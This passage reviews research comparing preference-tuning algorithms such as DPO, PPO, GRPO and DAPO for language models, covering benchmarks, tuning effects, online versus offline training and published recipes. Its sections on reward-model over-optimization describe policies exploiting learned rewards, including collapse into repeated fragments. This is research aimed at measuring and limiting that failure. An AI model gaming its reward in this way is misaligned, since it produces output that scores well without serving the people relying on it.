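By early 2024 DPO led many academic benchmarks, although OpenAI and Anthropic had trained ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues investigated this mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on dialogues and Code Llama models on competitive programming, where PPO's reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of introductory APPS problems solved within five attempts, and the share of CodeContests problems solved when the model may submit 10 of 1,000 samples.

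| Training | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

PPO's gain grew with model size, and at 7 billion parameters neither PPO nor DPO improved on supervised training. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks like the result of a failed run rather than a fair measurement of the method, since the model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code.

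Xu and colleagues gave PPO more attention than DPO. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, searched over batch sizes and trained for one epoch on code. They trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They also improved PPO one component at a time, which made a large difference on code. With a batch size of 64, their basic PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

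In dialogue, the same changes made little difference, and even basic PPO scored higher than DPO on a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large by chance about a fifth of the time. Human raters also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%, but agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of comparisons.

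Xu and colleagues also argue against DPO on theoretical grounds. They prove that any policy PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has further solutions that PPO excludes. In their example, the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0, and in the only comparison in the data, A is preferred to B. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss because it never produces B. PPO's KL penalty rules out this policy because the reference model never produces C.

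The example works only if the reference policy gives C zero probability. A softmax gives every response some probability, and Rafailov and colleagues had shown that any policy is then the KL-penalized optimum for some reward function. A reward model trained on the same single comparison could give C an unreasonably high score, and PPO would then favor C. The practical difference between DPO and PPO must therefore come from how reward models and policies generalize to responses outside the data.

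Experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, support that reading. DPO did badly when the training pairs looked unlike the model's own text, and improved as that gap closed:

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| DPO, starting from a general instruction model | 55.4% |
| DPO, after supervised training on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% |
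| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% |
| PPO, starting from the general instruction model | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful by the dataset's own evaluation model.

### The larger effect of data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more even comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open instruction model, separately with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, each with at most 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. They tuned both methods in pilot runs, including nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO. They then evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks and averaged the results by category.

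| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, with a small but statistically significant average lead of 0.7 points. Its largest lead was 2.9 points in coding, and it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by less than a point.

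The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Among the four datasets cut to the same size, DPO's average ranged from 56.7 to 61.0, a spread about six times the gap between the algorithms. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains synthetic comparisons based on separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The quality of the responses mattered little. Training on 10,000 pairs written by strong, middling or weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

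Improving the reward model helped less than one might expect.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Gain from choosing the best of 16 samples | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly, produced the worst policy of the four. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback nearly doubled the gain from selecting among samples, but it raised the PPO policy's average score by only 0.6 points, mostly through grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). When PPO used GSM8K's training questions as prompts, a large reward model raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. PPO can use such prompts without labels,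 whereas offline DPO needs a labeled pair of responses for each one.

PPO also led DPO with Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1, when the reward model was the same size as the policy, although the paper's text describes DPO as better there. With a larger reward model and a different mix of prompts, PPO's average dropped to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is small for a method that can fail like this and takes much more computation. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but did not measure it.

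### Fresh samples or a fixed dataset

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in its loss and in the source of its training responses. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined these properties separately. They found that on-policy sampling and a negative gradient, which makes bad responses less likely, matter most when good responses are rare under the starting model. Supervised training on the best responses lacks the negative gradient, while DPO has it but is usually off-policy.

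In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with the same loss, IPO, on either freshly generated responses or a fixed dataset. The online version produced better text at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Poor data coverage did not fully explain the gap, since an offline run still lagged when it trained on a shuffled set of the responses an online run had generated. The offline policies became good at telling better responses from worse ones, but not equally good at writing better responses.

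This advantage is puzzling, because neither the reward model nor the new samples it scores contain any information about human preferences beyond the original comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline training reach the same optimum under idealized conditions, when the available reward models correspond exactly to the available policies. They attribute the difference in practice to a gap between generation and verification. Judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a good reward model takes fewer comparisons than learning a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for these simple reward models, while DPO must find a good policy directly among the many that fit the data.

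If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing a response is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and fresh samples no longer helped. The explanation also fits the results on programming, where tests make code easy to check but writing it remains hard. It isn't specific to PPO, so DPO with fresh samples and a good judge should benefit as well.

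### Sweeps across many algorithms

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm the same budget. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. For each method, they tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations per task and reward. The study took over 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google TPUs. They then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare each method's best outputs with the supervised model's on 200 prompts.

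| Algorithm | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring of several samples. The paper lists this method and IPO among the consistently top-performing methods, but on dialogues IPO barely beat the untrained baseline. Only GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline were near the top on both tasks. The study ran DPO with new preferences collected during training, so the DPO result does not apply to the usual offline version.

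With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, too wide to rank the leading methods. The judge was also right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, even a model that was always better than the baseline would win about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% win rate could be noise, but it may also mean that the judge shares some of the reward model's errors, because both are Gemma models.

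The methods had equal search budgets, but the searches were not equally useful. The third setting searched for PPO was the sampling temperature (1, 1.5 or 2), while $\lambda$, the clipping range and the number of passes over each batch were left out. Many methods did best at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the grid, so their optimum may be lower still. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning of one algorithm might beat the results of their broad survey.

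In December 2025, Lian compared PPO, GRPO and DAPO by using each to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with verifiable rewards on Countdown, an arithmetic game. Lian then tested the trained models on general benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
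| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO are nearly tied. DAPO leads by two to three points on two benchmarks, but Lian tested only one small model, varied settings one at a time, and gives no error bars. Dynamic sampling made each training step over 25% longer without improving accuracy, although it produced the largest single gain in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can discard correct responses and reinforce inferior ones. That does not match DAPO as published, which discards only groups whose rewards are all equal. The benefit of dynamic sampling may depend on how many such groups a dataset produces.

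### Ceilings and speed

Short runs can also rank algorithms wrongly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how accuracy on held-out mathematical problems grows with training. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the computation used, $R_0$ the starting accuracy and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply accuracy rises.

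Suppose two methods start at 0.30 with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and needs 1,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain, while the second has a ceiling of 0.55 and needs 500. The second method leads 0.467 to 0.45 after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails 0.537 to 0.57 after 9,000, so stopping the comparison at 1,000 would mean choosing the method that performs worse with more compute.

| Choice | Main effect |
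|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's loss | Higher ceiling |
| 32-bit numbers in the output layer | Higher ceiling, 0.61 instead of 0.52 |
| Longer responses or larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Way of averaging the loss over tokens | Speed |
| Way of normalizing advantages | Speed |
| Order of the training problems | Speed |

The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, combines CISPO with the 32-bit output layer and normalization over the whole batch, and removes prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. A curve fitted to an early part of training predicted the later accuracy of a ScaleRL run that used 100,000 GPU-hours.

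These results suggest that GRPO's much-debated division by the standard deviation matters less than numerical precision. But the ceilings are extrapolations that varied by about 0.02 across repeated runs, so small differences between them mean little. The experiments also mainly tested mathematics with verifiable rewards. With a learned reward model, a higher ceiling on the measured reward could simply mean more over-optimization.

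### Over-optimization by algorithm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization with a large reward model in the role of the human raters. Its choices trained smaller reward models, and the researchers optimized policies against those while tracking the large model's true score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

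$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Here $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.

For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the true score peaks at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at $d=4$. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 150 samples. PPO reached a similar score at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$, so two methods with the same divergence may not have exploited a reward model equally. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the true score fell. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the true score attainable at a given divergence.

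Direct methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another loss for preference pairs. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula fitted the curves well. With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Removing the explicit reward model also removes one way to monitor the problem, since the implicit reward is a poor guide to responses outside the data.

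In later comparisons, whether over-optimization appeared depended on the test. When Ivison and colleagues trained longer with PPO, scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, kept improving, while accuracy on GSM8K and on instructions with checkable constraints fell. In Spangher and colleagues' sweep, some policies with high rewards had collapsed into repeated outputs, including a long string of the fragment "increa". No published study measures PPO, GRPO and DPO against the same true reward across a wide range of divergences, which would be the direct way to rank them on over-optimization.

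### Algorithms in published recipes

Developers' reports show which methods they kept after internal testing. The table draws on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), *Tülu 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024), the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2024 and 2025), *Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot AI, 2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025), as well as the DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax reports from earlier sections.

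| Model | Year | Direct preference method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | DPO, over several rounds | None |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | DPO with length normalization | PPO with verifiable rewards |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | DPO | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | None reported | GRPO |
| Kimi k1.5 | 2025 | DPO, tested for shortening answers | Mirror descent with a group-mean baseline |
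| Qwen3 | 2025 | None reported | GRPO, later GSPO |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | None reported | CISPO |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DPO | GRPO with changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | None reported | GRPO with a corrected KL estimate |
| MiniMax-M2 series | 2026 | None reported | CISPO |

At each step, Kimi's mirror descent solves an optimization problem with a KL penalty relative to the current policy. Like GRPO, it needs no critic. Tülu 3 is the only model in the table trained with a critic. Meta wrote that it had explored PPO for Llama 3, but DPO took less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta added a small supervised loss on the chosen responses to the DPO objective to limit likelihood displacement.

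Most closed laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not disclose the algorithms behind their current models. The published recipes therefore show that open developers have moved strongly away from the critic, but not which algorithms the most capable models use. Developers also copy each other's working code, so similar recipes are not independent tests.

### Why the comparisons disagree

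PPO ranks higher in studies that put more effort into tuning it. It came first in the studies by Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues, who tuned it in detail. It did poorly in Ahmadian and colleagues' study, which tried two learning rates, and in Spangher and colleagues' sweep. DPO is also sensitive to tuning. Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while Ivison and colleagues' search settled on $\beta=0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

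Studies also sometimes use the same name for different algorithms. Xu and colleagues ran PPO with $\lambda=1$, which brings it closer to REINFORCE. Their result supports online training with an accurate reward, but it is not evidence that PPO's token-by-token credit assignment helps. "DPO" means training on a fixed dataset in one study and on fresh samples in another.

Code and dialogue also differ in their rewards. An online method can check every new program exactly with unit tests, but for dialogue it relies on a learned reward model, which can only extend the judgments that DPO already uses. PPO's lead over DPO should therefore be larger on code than on dialogue, as it was.

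Song's survey describes language-model judges that favor longer answers, answers from their own model family and the answer they read first. Xu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders to control for order, but they did not control for length. Some algorithms make answers longer and others make them shorter, so a judge that favors long answers can change the ranking even if the answers are equally good.

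Scores depend on the test conditions even when answers are graded exactly. Lian tested the same model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, on 500 MATH problems with different limits on response length. It scored 52.2% with a limit of 2,500 tokens and 73.4% with a limit of 16,000. This 21-point gap is larger than almost every difference between algorithms in these studies.
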